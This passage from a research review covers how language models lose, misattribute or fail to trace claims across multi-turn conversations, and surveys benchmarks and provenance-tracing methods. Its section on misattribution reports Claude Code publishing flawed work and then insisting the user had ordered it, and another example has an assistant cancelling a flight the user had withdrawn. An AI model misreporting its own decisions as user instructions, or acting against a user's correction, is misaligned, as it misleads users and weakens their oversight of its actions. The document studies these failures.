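Most of the 13 models scored lower after the lead-in questions, and most contradicted the reference answers more. Some of the drops were small, such as Qwen-2.5-7B's from 19.9 to 17.7 out of 100 and Qwen-2.5-32B's from 22.9 to 22.1. The newest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro both with and without the lead-in questions.

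Part of a drop like this may come from longer answers rather than wrong ones. Suppose a reference answer contains five facts, and a model makes eight statements, four of which each match a different fact. Then $p$ is 0.5, $r$ is 0.8 and the score is about 0.62. If the model adds four true statements that aren't in the reference answer, $p$ falls to 0.33 and the score to 0.47. Answers did become wordier in the longer conversations. Qwen-2.5-7B used about 367 tokens (words or parts of words) per correct fact when the question was asked alone, and 544 when the question came last.

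The scores in *KnowMT-Bench* measure how much of an expert's reference answer the model gave and how much of it the model contradicted. The model never sees that answer, so it can't be faithful or unfaithful to it, and the benchmark is also not a direct test of attribution.

### Length or earlier mistakes?

A long conversation history could harm an answer just by being long, or because of what it contains. *KnowMT-Bench* includes several experiments to distinguish these two causes.

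First, the researchers had Qwen-2.5-7B answer the final question given more or less of the conversation history. Longer histories made its answers wordier and slightly lowered the main score, but had no clear effect on how often they contradicted the reference answer.

Then, for 100 finance questions, they replaced the model's own earlier answers with correct ones written by people. Qwen-2.5-7B did better with this history than with its own answers or with no history, so earlier turns can help if they are correct.

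The last experiment used 85 questions that GPT-4o could answer well on their own. The researchers changed the turn before the final question to contain one of three things:

- correct information on another subject
- an error on another subject
- an error on the same subject

The scores got worse in that order, and errors on the same subject worsened them by far the most. This fits the experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which the most common kinds of error disappeared once unrelated text replaced the assistant's earlier replies.

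In an advice conversation, most earlier errors are on the same subject as the later questions. If the tenant goes on to ask when to stop paying rent, the assistant's claim that the text was valid directly affects the answer. An unrelated mistake about a train time would probably do little harm.

Fetching documents at every turn raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score in the longer conversations from 17.7 to 41.0, about the same as its score with retrieval on the single question (40.8). Searching only before the last answer did nearly as well (40.2), which suggests that having evidence for the final question mattered most. Using the whole conversation as the search query at every turn was less effective (37.8). Katsis and colleagues had also found that searching with the whole conversation worked less well than searching with the last question.

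These conversations have at most five turns, and those in *HalluHard* have three. The finding that length alone does little harm may not hold for a conversation of a hundred turns.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often don't give all the relevant details at once. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues tested how models perform when they receive a complete instruction one piece at a time. Performance fell by about 30% on average, according to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Laban and colleagues called this getting "lost in conversation" and argued that models make assumptions too early, then stick to them when later messages suggest otherwise.

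Liu and colleagues repeated the test with newer models on four kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, choosing actions and solving mathematics problems. They put the pieces of the instructions in a logical order, because the original test had shuffled them. GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with complete instructions and 48.5% with the same ones in pieces. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 94.7% to 60.8%, even though it reasons step by step before answering.

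They blame a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. If a user adds a detail without objecting to the last answer, for example, a model may take this as approval when the user is really correcting it. To make the argument precise, they split the probability of a response $R$, given the conversation $C$, into two parts:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C).$$

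Here $I$ is a possible interpretation of what the user wants. $P(I \mid C)$ is how likely the model is to settle on that interpretation, and $P(R \mid I)$ is how likely it is to respond with $R$ if it does. If GPT-5.2 solves 91% of the tasks it understands correctly and none of those it misunderstands, a score of 48.5% would mean that it understood the user in about 53% of cases.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues put a second model, a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following rules drawn from a few earlier failures and successes. This raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6%.

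The result supports their view that working out what the user wants is a large part of the problem. But they also argue that a better model can't fix it, because the missing information isn't in the conversation. That doesn't fit the test well, since the user has supplied every piece of the original instruction by the last turn. The mediator is a language model too and does much better with the same messages, so the assistant could presumably learn to combine them. The two explanations are compatible, because holding on to an early assumption is one way a model can misunderstand the user.

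These scores measure whether the model completed the task, not whether its claims were supported. A program can fail because the model forgot a requirement, even if the model made no unsupported claim. But the same habit can produce unsupported claims. Suppose a user asks for a letter giving notice, and the assistant drafts one that says "I am the only tenant". The user then mentions that a flatmate is on the agreement too. If the assistant adds the flatmate's name but keeps that sentence, the letter contains a claim that the assistant made up and the user has contradicted.

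One of the mediator's rules is to collect numbers and other details only from the user's messages and to ignore the assistant's replies. This rule would help prevent the problem by keeping what the user said separate from what the assistant assumed.

### Changes of subject and changes of mind

In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Myung (2026) tested models from 2025 and earlier on three tasks, each in a short version and within a longer conversation with distractions.

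| Task | GPT-4o, short | GPT-4o, long | Gemini 2.5 Flash, short | Gemini 2.5 Flash, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer to five sentences | 96% | 63% | 96% | 89% |
| Choose the right tool as the subject changes | 100% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Record the details of a restaurant booking | 100% | 86% | 100% | 89% |

The first two tasks test only whether the assistant does what the user asked. A 13-sentence answer breaks the user's rule, but every sentence in it may have a source. Choosing a stock-price tool for a weather question is a mistake about what to do, though it could lead to a false claim if the assistant then reported the result as the weather.

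Changes of subject caused more trouble for some of the smaller models. Qwen3-32B's accuracy at choosing tools fell from 100% to 47%. The number of subjects mattered more than the number of turns. Across all the models, accuracy was 98% in conversations involving two tools and 64% in those involving five, but it showed no steady decline between 6 and 15 turns.

The booking task does bear on support, because the user's messages are the only source for the details. In one example, the user asks for a table for three at 7 pm on 18 April, mentions that a friend called Sarah had booked for 6 pm, then changes the party to four. The right answer is four people at 7 pm, and the error is to give 6 pm. (The published example seems to have these two answers the wrong way round.)

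A simple checker could miss this error because "6 pm" does appear in a user message. The checker has to know that the time belongs to Sarah's booking. It would also have to know that a booking for three people, which was correct when the user first asked, is now out of date. Accuracy on this task was lowest in conversations where users changed their minds, at 85% across all the models.

Suppose the tenant adds, "Sorry, I actually sent that text on 5 May". If the text counts as notice, the tenancy would then end on 2 June and the deposit would be due by 12 June. A checker that accepts any of the tenant's messages as evidence would pass both 31 May and 2 June as the end date. It needs to treat the correction as replacing the earlier date, as SKG-Eval does when a user asks to change a slogan. But it should not mark the assistant's original calculation as an arithmetic error, because 3 May was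 the only date available then.

### Confusion over who said what

A model can also retain a statement but attribute it to the wrong person. In *Claude mixes up who said what*, published in April 2026, Gareth Dwyer describes an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude told itself that some typos were intentional and published the work despite them, then insisted that Dwyer had given that instruction.

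Dwyer also collected examples from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a powerful processor, and later said the user had asked for it. In another, it asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

Dwyer first blamed the harness, the software that passes messages between the user and the model. He suspected that it was labelling some of Claude's internal messages as the user's. After he published the article, readers reported similar mistakes with other software and other companies' models, including ChatGPT. Some said the mistakes tended to occur when a conversation neared the limit of what the model could read. Dwyer added these reports to the article and noted that several people doubted his explanation.

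The labelled messages that the model received would show whether the software or the model was at fault in a particular case. If Claude's message carried the user's label, the software caused the error. The model was at fault if it credited the user despite a correct label. Screenshots can't settle the dispute or show how common the problem is.

A fault in the model is plausible because models infer who is speaking partly from the text's style, not only its label, according to earlier work cited in *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026).

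The distinction also affects which records a checker needs. A correctly labelled transcript is enough to refute a false claim that "you told me to publish it". But if the software labelled Claude's message as the user's, the checker would find the instruction under the user's name and accept the claim. To catch the error, the checker would have to compare the transcript with a log of what the user typed.

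### Two models with a shared memory

In October 2026, Xu studied whether a language model that reads another model's key-value cache can still distinguish its own information from the other model's. This cache stores intermediate results for text a model has read, and some systems let one model read another's cache instead of sending it a written message.

He gave two copies of a small model different cards about choosing a delivery service. One card might tell its copy to prefer the fastest delivery, and the other to prefer the most reliable. Only the first card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. He then let the second copy read the first one's cache and asked it what the surcharge was and which priority it had been assigned.

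The second copy always gave the right surcharge, so the information had reached it. But it also named its partner's priority as its own in about half of its answers, with both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so without the link. Rewriting the partner's card in the third person, so that it clearly described somebody else, made almost no difference.

The arrangement of the two memories did matter. At first, the partner's cache occupied the same positions as the receiver's own text. When Xu moved the cache in front of that text, errors fell from 49.3% to 5.0% in Qwen but only from 49.1% to 43.4% in Llama. Even Qwen still couldn't reliably tell whose priority was whose, and when asked for the partner's priority, it answered correctly less often than before the move (12.8%, down from 17.3%).

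The models' reports did not help detect the problem. When Xu doubled the weight of the linked memory, 96.1% of Qwen's answers stated that another participant's memory had been inserted, but so did 93.9% when the inserted memory was only a copy of Qwen's own.

Ordinary chat assistants don't share caches in this way, so the study doesn't explain the mistakes that Dwyer describes. It does show that a model can have the right information without correctly identifying its source. Misattribution was much less common with written messages. When the partner sent a short text signed with its name, neither model attributed the partner's priority to itself. Without the signature, Qwen did so in 14.6% of answers and Llama in none.

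### What a summary leaves out

Systems often shorten a long conversation by replacing its early turns with a summary. This can remove the information that a checker needs even if nothing in the summary is plainly false. A system might store the tenancy conversation like this:

> "28 days' notice. Landlord accepts texts. Notice given 3 May. Tenancy ends 31 May. Deposit due by 10 June."

Here is what has gone missing:

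| Summary | Conversation | What the summary leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days' notice | The agreement requires 28 days' notice, by signed letter. | The signed letter |
| Landlord accepts texts | The tenant said that the landlord had agreed to one. | That only the tenant has said so |
| Notice given 3 May | The tenant said, "I texted on 3 May". | That the notice was a text, which may not count |
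| Tenancy ends 31 May | The assistant calculated this date. | That the date depends on the text being valid |
| Deposit due by 10 June | The assistant added 10 days. | That this depends on the previous date |

The first omission is especially harmful because the agreement's requirement for a signed letter was the best reason to doubt that the text was valid. A model given only the summary would have no sign of a problem.

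The summary also makes it impossible to apply the rule that accepts documents and user assertions but not the assistant's own conclusions. Suppose the tenant later asks when to chase the landlord for the deposit, and the assistant says "after 10 June". A checker that accepts the summary will pass this date because the summary states it, but rejecting the summary would also discard the date of the text, which the tenant supplied.

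A slightly longer summary avoids most of this:

> "The agreement requires 28 days' notice by signed letter and return of the deposit within 10 days of the tenancy's end. The tenant says the landlord agreed to accept a text and that they sent it on 3 May. The assistant calculated that, if the text counts as notice, the tenancy ends on 31 May and the deposit is due by 10 June."

This version is about twice as long, but it separates the three sources and keeps the condition on the dates. Because a model wrote the summary, it still isn't independent evidence for the claims it contains. A checker can use it to find the relevant turns or documents, if the system has kept them.

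A summary can also attribute claims to the wrong person. For example, "the landlord confirmed that notice by text is valid" combines the tenant's report with the assistant's conclusion and attributes both to someone who never took part in the conversation. The new claim looks better supported than either original because the landlord is a better source on the subject than the tenant or the assistant.

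### Better answers from a shorter history

Shortening the history can still improve answers. In *KnowMT-Bench*, Qwen-2.5-32B summarised the earlier turns or selected the useful parts before answering the final question. Its main score was 24.1 with either method, compared with 22.1 with the full history and 22.9 without any history.

However, the score for contradicting the reference answer rose slightly, from 3.1 with the full history to 3.3 with a summary and 3.2 with selected parts. The shorter histories helped the model include more of the right facts but didn't make it less likely to say something false. Telling the model to rely mainly on its own knowledge didn't help either, as the main score with that instruction was 21.9.

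For attribution, selecting parts of the history seems better than summarising it, if the selection keeps the original wording and the speaker's name. The two methods scored about the same, and with selection a checker could still read what the tenant said. The experiment scored only the final answers, so it didn't test whether selection is better for attribution.

Summaries were less useful when instructions arrived in pieces. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini averaged 53.6% on the four tasks without help and 54.7% with a summary. On database queries, the summary lowered its score from 52.5% to 44.9%. A query can fail because a single condition is missing, and summaries tend to drop such details.

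### Facts stored for later

Liu and colleagues also tested Mem0, a long-term memory system that stores facts about the user outside the conversation and retrieves them when they seem relevant. Mem0 raised GPT-4o-mini's average from 53.6% to 56.5%, while their mediator raised it to 73.9%. They conclude that remembering facts isn't enough, since the model also has to work out how the facts apply to the current request. For example, a memory might record that the user wants a Python script, but not which of the earlier requirements the script has to meet.

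That comparison may be unfair to Mem0, because the conversations were short enough for the model to read in full. A memory system should help most when the original messages are no longer available. The test also measured only task completion, so a memory system could score well even if it stored "landlord accepts texts" without recording who said so.

Spoken conversations show that a model can also lose the user's words while the conversation is still going on. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Your Voice Assistant Remember?*, asked open voice models about details from earlier in conversations that averaged about 10 turns. An LLM judge scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5:

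| Voice model | Details from the user's turns | Details from the model's turns |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 1.94 | 2.76 |
| Lyra | 2.51 | 3.16 |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.73 | 2.28 |
| MiniCPM-o | 2.44 | 2.84 |

All four voice models recalled their own turns better than the user's. Kim and colleagues explain that these models keep their own turns as both text and speech, but have only the sound of the user's turns. Text models related to three of the four showed the opposite pattern, scoring about 4.3 for the user's turns and 3.8 to 3.9 for their own. These are small models from 2025 or earlier, and newer voice assistants may not have the same weakness.

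Where it does occur, it affects the claims that are hardest to check another way. A voice assistant that forgets its own statement about the notice period can reread the agreement, but only the tenant can say when the text was sent. Kim and colleagues used a separate search system to look for relevant passages from earlier in the conversation, then gave the results to the models. This helped only a little, partly because wrong passages easily misled the models.

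Stored facts can also go out of date. If the landlord writes in June to deny ever agreeing to a text, the entry "landlord accepts texts" should no longer be treated as current, but it is still true that the tenant said so in May. A memory that records only the fact can't withdraw the claim and still show that the tenant made it. To do both, it would need to store at least the speaker and date with each entry, and mark an entry as disputed when a later message contradicts it.

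## How can a claim be traced to the turn where it entered?

In its last reply in the tenancy conversation, the assistant tells the tenant to expect the deposit by 10 June. That date depends on the agreement, two of the tenant's messages and two earlier replies, but the assistant mentions none of them. A checker can trace the date by looking for the text that supports it or the text that led the model to write it, which are not always the same.

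### Support and influence

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind of search corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. It applies the second term only to a model's training data. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to the text a model reads before it answers. Support and influence are plainer names for the two relations.

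A sentence can influence a claim without supporting it, as when a model misreads "within 10 days" in an agreement as "within 10 weeks". A document can also support a claim it didn't influence, if the model already knew the fact from its training and would have stated it anyway.

The research literature often uses one term for both support and influence. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski et al., 2025) uses "context attribution" to mean finding the sentences that support an answer, while *ContextCite* uses it to mean finding the text that influenced one. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on that document. A reply can therefore be faithful to its evidence while its citations are unfaithful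 by this definition, because the model did not rely on the documents it cited.

A model's citations don't reliably show which sources influenced its answer. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage about an old Batman episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the passage about the episode.

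Across four datasets, the citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9% of statements. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had reported rates of up to 57% with a much larger model. The test shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, although it doesn't prove that the model ignored the Ledger passage the first time.

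### Measuring influence by removing text

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues propose, measures influence directly. It treats each sentence of the input as a possible source and makes a few dozen copies of the input, each with a random selection of sentences removed. For each copy, it calculates the probability $p$ that the model would write the original statement. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

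$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is in the copy and 0 if it isn't. A large positive weight $w_i$ means that removing the sentence makes the statement much less likely. For the claim that notice is 28 days, the sentence in the agreement should have a large weight. If the model would have said 28 days whichever sentences were removed, no sentence should have a large weight.

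Usually only a few sentences matter for a given statement, so the method needs fewer copies than there are sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough for an input of 98 sentences, but that still meant running the model 32 times to explain one statement.

Conversations also repeat information, which makes influence harder to measure. Once the assistant has said "28 days", a later reply could take the figure from the agreement or from the assistant's earlier message. Removing only one of these may barely change the reply, because the other still contains the figure. A formula that adds up separate weights for each source can't fully represent this overlap.

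### Reading the model's attention

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) avoids most of the computation by using attention weights, which the model has already calculated. These weights control how much each earlier word contributes when the model produces the next one. A model has many sets of these weights, called heads, and some reveal much more about sources than others.

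In one of their examples, a model answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. Averaging all the heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word. Their method, AT2, instead learns how much to rely on each head:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s).$$

The term $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to source $s$, averaged over the words of the statement. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is high for heads whose attention predicts what happens when a source is removed. AT2 learns these coefficients once per model, from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each. After that, explaining a statement takes less than half as long as running the model once, and the scores are about as accurate as those from methods that remove text for each statement.

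### Why a single pass stops too early

Both methods can score the turns of a conversation, but a single pass finds only what influenced the last reply directly. *Tokengeist* shows the problem with a conversation between a customer and an airline's assistant. In turn 28, the assistant says "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The information came from several places:

- In turn 3, the customer gave a user ID, which the assistant used to look up the booking.
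- In turn 9, a tool returned the booking record, including the insurance.
- In turn 23, the customer gave a health reason for cancelling.
- In turn 24, the assistant combined the reason with the record and decided that the customer was eligible.

A single pass missed turns 3 and 23 and gave its highest score to turn 27. That turn confirms the cancellation but has no information on whether the insurance applies, so reading it would not help anyone check the claim.

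The *Tokengeist* researchers call this failure provenance collapse. By turn 28, the model has little reason to look back at the health reason, because turn 24 has already used it. The original source then gets a low score even though the claim depends on it. (Turn 27 doesn't restate the health reason either, so this example probably includes an ordinary scoring error as well.)

### Tracing one step at a time

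Tokengeist repeats the search from each turn it finds:

1. Score every sentence before the claim, using a method such as AT2 or averaged attention. Each turn gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence.
2. Keep the three highest-scoring turns.
3. If one of them is a user message or a system message (the developer's instructions to the model), stop there, because its content came from outside the model.
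4. If one is a tool result, go to the assistant turn that called the tool, and search from there for the source of the details in the call.
5. If one is an assistant turn, return to step 1 and explain that whole turn, using only the turns before it.
6. After at most eight steps back, prune the weak links. A link stays only if its score is at least 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

Tokengeist uses a relative cut-off because attention scores are small and vary a lot from turn to turn. For example, if three links from one turn score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, the cut-off is 0.085, so Tokengeist keeps the first two.

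The result is a provenance graph $G = (V, E, w)$. The nodes $V$ are turns, and the turn containing the claim is the root. A link $(T_i, T_j)$ in $E$ means that turn $T_i$ depends on turn $T_j$, and $w$ gives the link's score. Every link points to an earlier turn, so the graph can't contain a loop. In a finished trace, every path ends at a user or system message.

### How well the traces match the reference graphs

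To test the method, the researchers built MTCABench, which has 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. Of the conversations, 109 come from ConFETTI, which covers tasks such as booking hotels and doctors' appointments, and 576 come from TauBench, which covers airline and retail customer service. Each claim has a reference graph. The longest path back from a claim averages 3.6 links in ConFETTI and 6.9 in TauBench, with a maximum of 17.

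Edge F1 measures how well the predicted links match those in the reference graph, penalising both missing and extra links. Source recall is the share of the original sources that the trace reaches. Suppose a reply depends on an earlier reply, which depends on a user message. A method that finds only the link between the two replies has an edge F1 of 67% but a source recall of 0%.

This table shows percentages averaged over four language models. "Tool links" means a single pass plus the fixed link from each tool result to the call that produced it.

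| Scorer and dataset | Edge F1: single pass | Edge F1: tool links | Edge F1: Tokengeist | Source recall: single pass | Source recall: tool links | Source recall: Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention, ConFETTI | 38.4 | 56.7 | 70.3 | 33.7 | 52.0 | 91.9 |
| AT2, ConFETTI | 40.2 | 58.5 | 72.4 | 39.1 | 56.0 | 92.5 |
| Averaged attention, TauBench | 18.8 | 30.4 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 16.2 | 86.9 |
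| AT2, TauBench | 18.1 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 86.2 |

With these two scorers, source recall on TauBench rises from 18% to 87% on average. The fixed tool links account for over half of the improvement in edge F1 on ConFETTI and about a third on TauBench. But they add only about one point to source recall on TauBench, so nearly all of the rise in recall comes from searching again at each assistant turn.

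The improvement also appears with scorers that don't use attention. With ContextCite as the scorer, edge F1 on TauBench rose from 17.1% to 48.6%. With a scorer that only compares the meanings of sentences, source recall rose from 39.8% to 76.5%, but edge F1 rose only from 10.3% to 14.7%.

That last result is a reason to be careful with source recall, which doesn't penalise extra sources. A trace that listed every user and system message would score 100%. The high recall is impressive only alongside a reasonable edge F1, and on TauBench even the better traces get many links wrong.

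A single pass might also miss sources because they are far back in the conversation. To separate the effect of distance from that of the number of links, the researchers compared sources at similar distances. In ConFETTI, a single pass with averaged attention found 65% of sources that were one link away and within four turns of the claim. It found 30% of sources that were two or three links away within the same four turns, and 32% of those one link away but ten or more turns back.

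The researchers conclude that the number of links matters far more than distance, but this conclusion relies on sources at least four links away, which are rare within four turns. At two or three links, the number of links and distance seem to matter about equally. Tokengeist found around 90% of the ConFETTI sources in all these groups.

### The deposit deadline

If the agreement is in the system message of the tenancy conversation, tracing the claim that the deposit is due by 10 June requires four pieces of information.

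| What the claim needs | Where the assistant last stated or used it | Where it entered | Is it supported there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit back within 10 days | Second reply | The agreement | Yes |
| Notice is 28 days | First reply | The agreement | Yes |
| The text went out on 3 May | Last reply | The tenant's last message | Yes, if the tenant's word counts |
| The text counts as notice | Second reply | The tenant's remark that the landlord agreed | No |

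A single pass from the last reply would probably find the tenant's last message and the assistant's second reply. Tokengeist would then search from the second reply and should reach both the agreement and the tenant's remark about the landlord.

This trace would be complete because every path ends at the agreement or at something the tenant wrote. But the claim that the text counts as notice would still be unsupported, because the tenant's remark influenced the claim without justifying it. Tokengeist stops at user messages because information enters the conversation there, reliable or not.

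To find the weak point, a checker also has to test each link for support. Going back from 10 June, the checker finds that the first claim to fail the "According to" test on its own evidence is "a text is valid". Some evidence supports combining the two searches in this way. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues found that language models checked their own statements much better when given the sources that ContextCite had identified.

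Tokengeist's graph is too coarse to do this alone, because its nodes are whole turns. The assistant's second reply contains both an unsupported claim (the text is valid) and a supported one (the deposit comes back within 10 days). A link to that reply doesn't show which claim the last reply used. The method also records the relevant passage in each turn, but its best scores for matching the reference passages were 48.2% on ConFETTI and 40.1% on TauBench. A checker would do better to split each turn into claims first.

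The rule for tool results also needs to change if the aim is to find support. In the airline conversation, the booking record shows that the customer has insurance, but Tokengeist traces the claim past the record to the message containing the user ID. The assistant used that ID to find the record, but the message contains nothing about insurance. A checker should treat the record itself as a source.

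Because of this rule, source recall mostly measures whether a trace reaches the right user messages. The F1 score is more useful to a checker because it measures how well a trace identifies all the relevant turns, including tool results. On TauBench, it rose from 22.1% to 68.5% with averaged attention.

### Finding where an error entered

When a claim is wrong, it is often most useful to find the text that influenced it. In one MTCABench conversation, a user asks the assistant to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The assistant cancels the flight anyway and reports that it did. The trace should lead to the user's first request, which explains the mistake, rather than to the correction the assistant ignored.

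On claims that the benchmark marks as wrong, Tokengeist with averaged attention found the misleading sources with an F1 of 66%, compared with 16% for a single pass. It was no better than a single pass at finding the text that would have corrected the claim (28% and 30%). Someone who wants to fix the reply therefore needs to search for evidence separately.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find errors by reading transcripts. The models had to name the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right final answer. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named that step in 41.1% of the faulty transcripts. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on transcripts of up to five steps to 23.9% on those with eleven or more.

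These scores are low partly because the researchers removed transcripts on which four language models all agreed. The task is also hard for people, whose first answers matched on 77.9% of transcripts. Errors that came from the user were easier to locate than errors in using tools, with five commercial models averaging 47.9% on the first kind and 11.6% on the second.

*Tracing the Cascade* (2026) also tests the suspected cause by editing that step and rerunning the agent from there to see whether the answer becomes correct. In the tenancy conversation, this would mean changing "a text is valid" to "a text may not count" and asking the last question again. If the assistant then gave 10 June only on the condition that the text was valid, the earlier claim would be the likely cause of the overconfident answer.

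### How far the results reach

Language models produced MTCABench's reference graphs. GPT-5.4 chose the claims and drew the first set of graphs. Automatic checks found formal defects in 18.9% of these, such as a quotation that didn't appear in the turn it cited. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of the graphs and judged 95% acceptable. Three newer GPT models then redrew the graphs, and the final set consists mostly of versions that at least two of the four models agreed on. A person decided the 52 hardest cases.

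The final graphs have no formal defects, but a well-formed graph can still show the wrong source. The review of 100 graphs covered only the first set. The four models also come from one company and may share mistakes.

The benchmark probably contains few conclusions like "a text is valid" and few long paths without tool calls, because GPT-5.4 looked for specific facts that it could trace, such as dates and ID numbers, and fewer than 3% of the claims are marked as hallucinations.

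When Tokengeist uses attention, it needs access to a model's internal activity, so the researchers used four open models with at most 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's turns in TauBench, so the scores there describe how a small model processes the conversation, which may differ from how GPT-4.1 produced those turns.

To test whether this mattered, they had two of the small models rewrite the assistant's turns and then trace their own text. Tokengeist still beat a single pass every time. With Llama-3.1-8B and averaged attention, for instance, edge F1 on TauBench rose from 32.1% to 58.7%. But the test counted only claims whose whole path the model had regenerated, and these tended to have shorter paths.

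Tracing takes a modest amount of computation with attention and a large amount with removal. In the worst case, three branches at each of eight steps would require thousands of searches, but most paths end early. On one A100 processor, a trace on TauBench took a little over a second with averaged attention or AT2 and about 70 seconds with ContextCite.

### Keeping records as the conversation happens

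Tokengeist reconstructs links after the fact, but a system can also record some of them as it works. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of such records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish links by where they come from. Software can log that a tool returned a result. A person or a model can infer a link later, as Tokengeist does. The agent can also declare a link itself, for example by citing a source, but they consider this the weakest kind. A log never shows whether a source supports a claim, because somebody always has to compare the contents of the two. None of the benchmarks they catalogue tests the whole chain from sources to final answer.

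A logged link does not always show that a later step depended on an earlier one. The software described in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links a tool's output to a later tool call when a distinctive string, such as a web address or file name, appears in both. It can therefore link the two even if the later call did not depend on the earlier output.

Declared links are more useful if they are checked. In *TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a record alongside each sentence of its answer, naming a tool call, the evidence it returned, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that evidence. A verifier then checks that the call took place, that the evidence is genuine and that it supports the sentence. In training, one failed check reduces the reward for the whole answer to zero. With this training, 93.6% of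 answers were traceable, compared with 77.5% when the model had only learned from examples. However, the records point only to tool calls, so the model would have no way to cite the user as the source of a date.

*VeriGraph* (2026) describes a data analysis agent that builds its graph as it works. The graph has separate nodes for data and claims, and separate kinds of link for calculating a result, stating what the data show, and drawing one claim from another. This would suit the tenancy conversation better than a graph of whole turns, because "a text is valid" would have its own node, with no link to the agreement.

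Stored memories need links as well, since a summary can omit who said what. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a memory shared by several agents that records which entries each new entry came from and marks which entries are summaries. A checker that finds "tenancy ends 31 May" in such a memory could follow the links back to the original messages.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) stores the original wording of each sentence and, for conversations, the speaker's name. It also assigns a level of authority to each claim drawn from those sentences, and a claim based on several inputs gets the lowest level among them. The system uses these levels for security, but the same rule would work for evidence. The 10 June deadline would then rank no higher than one of its inputs, "a text is valid", however many of the others came from the agreement.

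*SAFE-Mem* makes an exception that lets the user raise a claim's authority by endorsing it. This makes sense for deciding what the user has authorised, but the exception would have to be removed here. If the tenant replied "great, 10 June it is", the deadline would have no more support than before.
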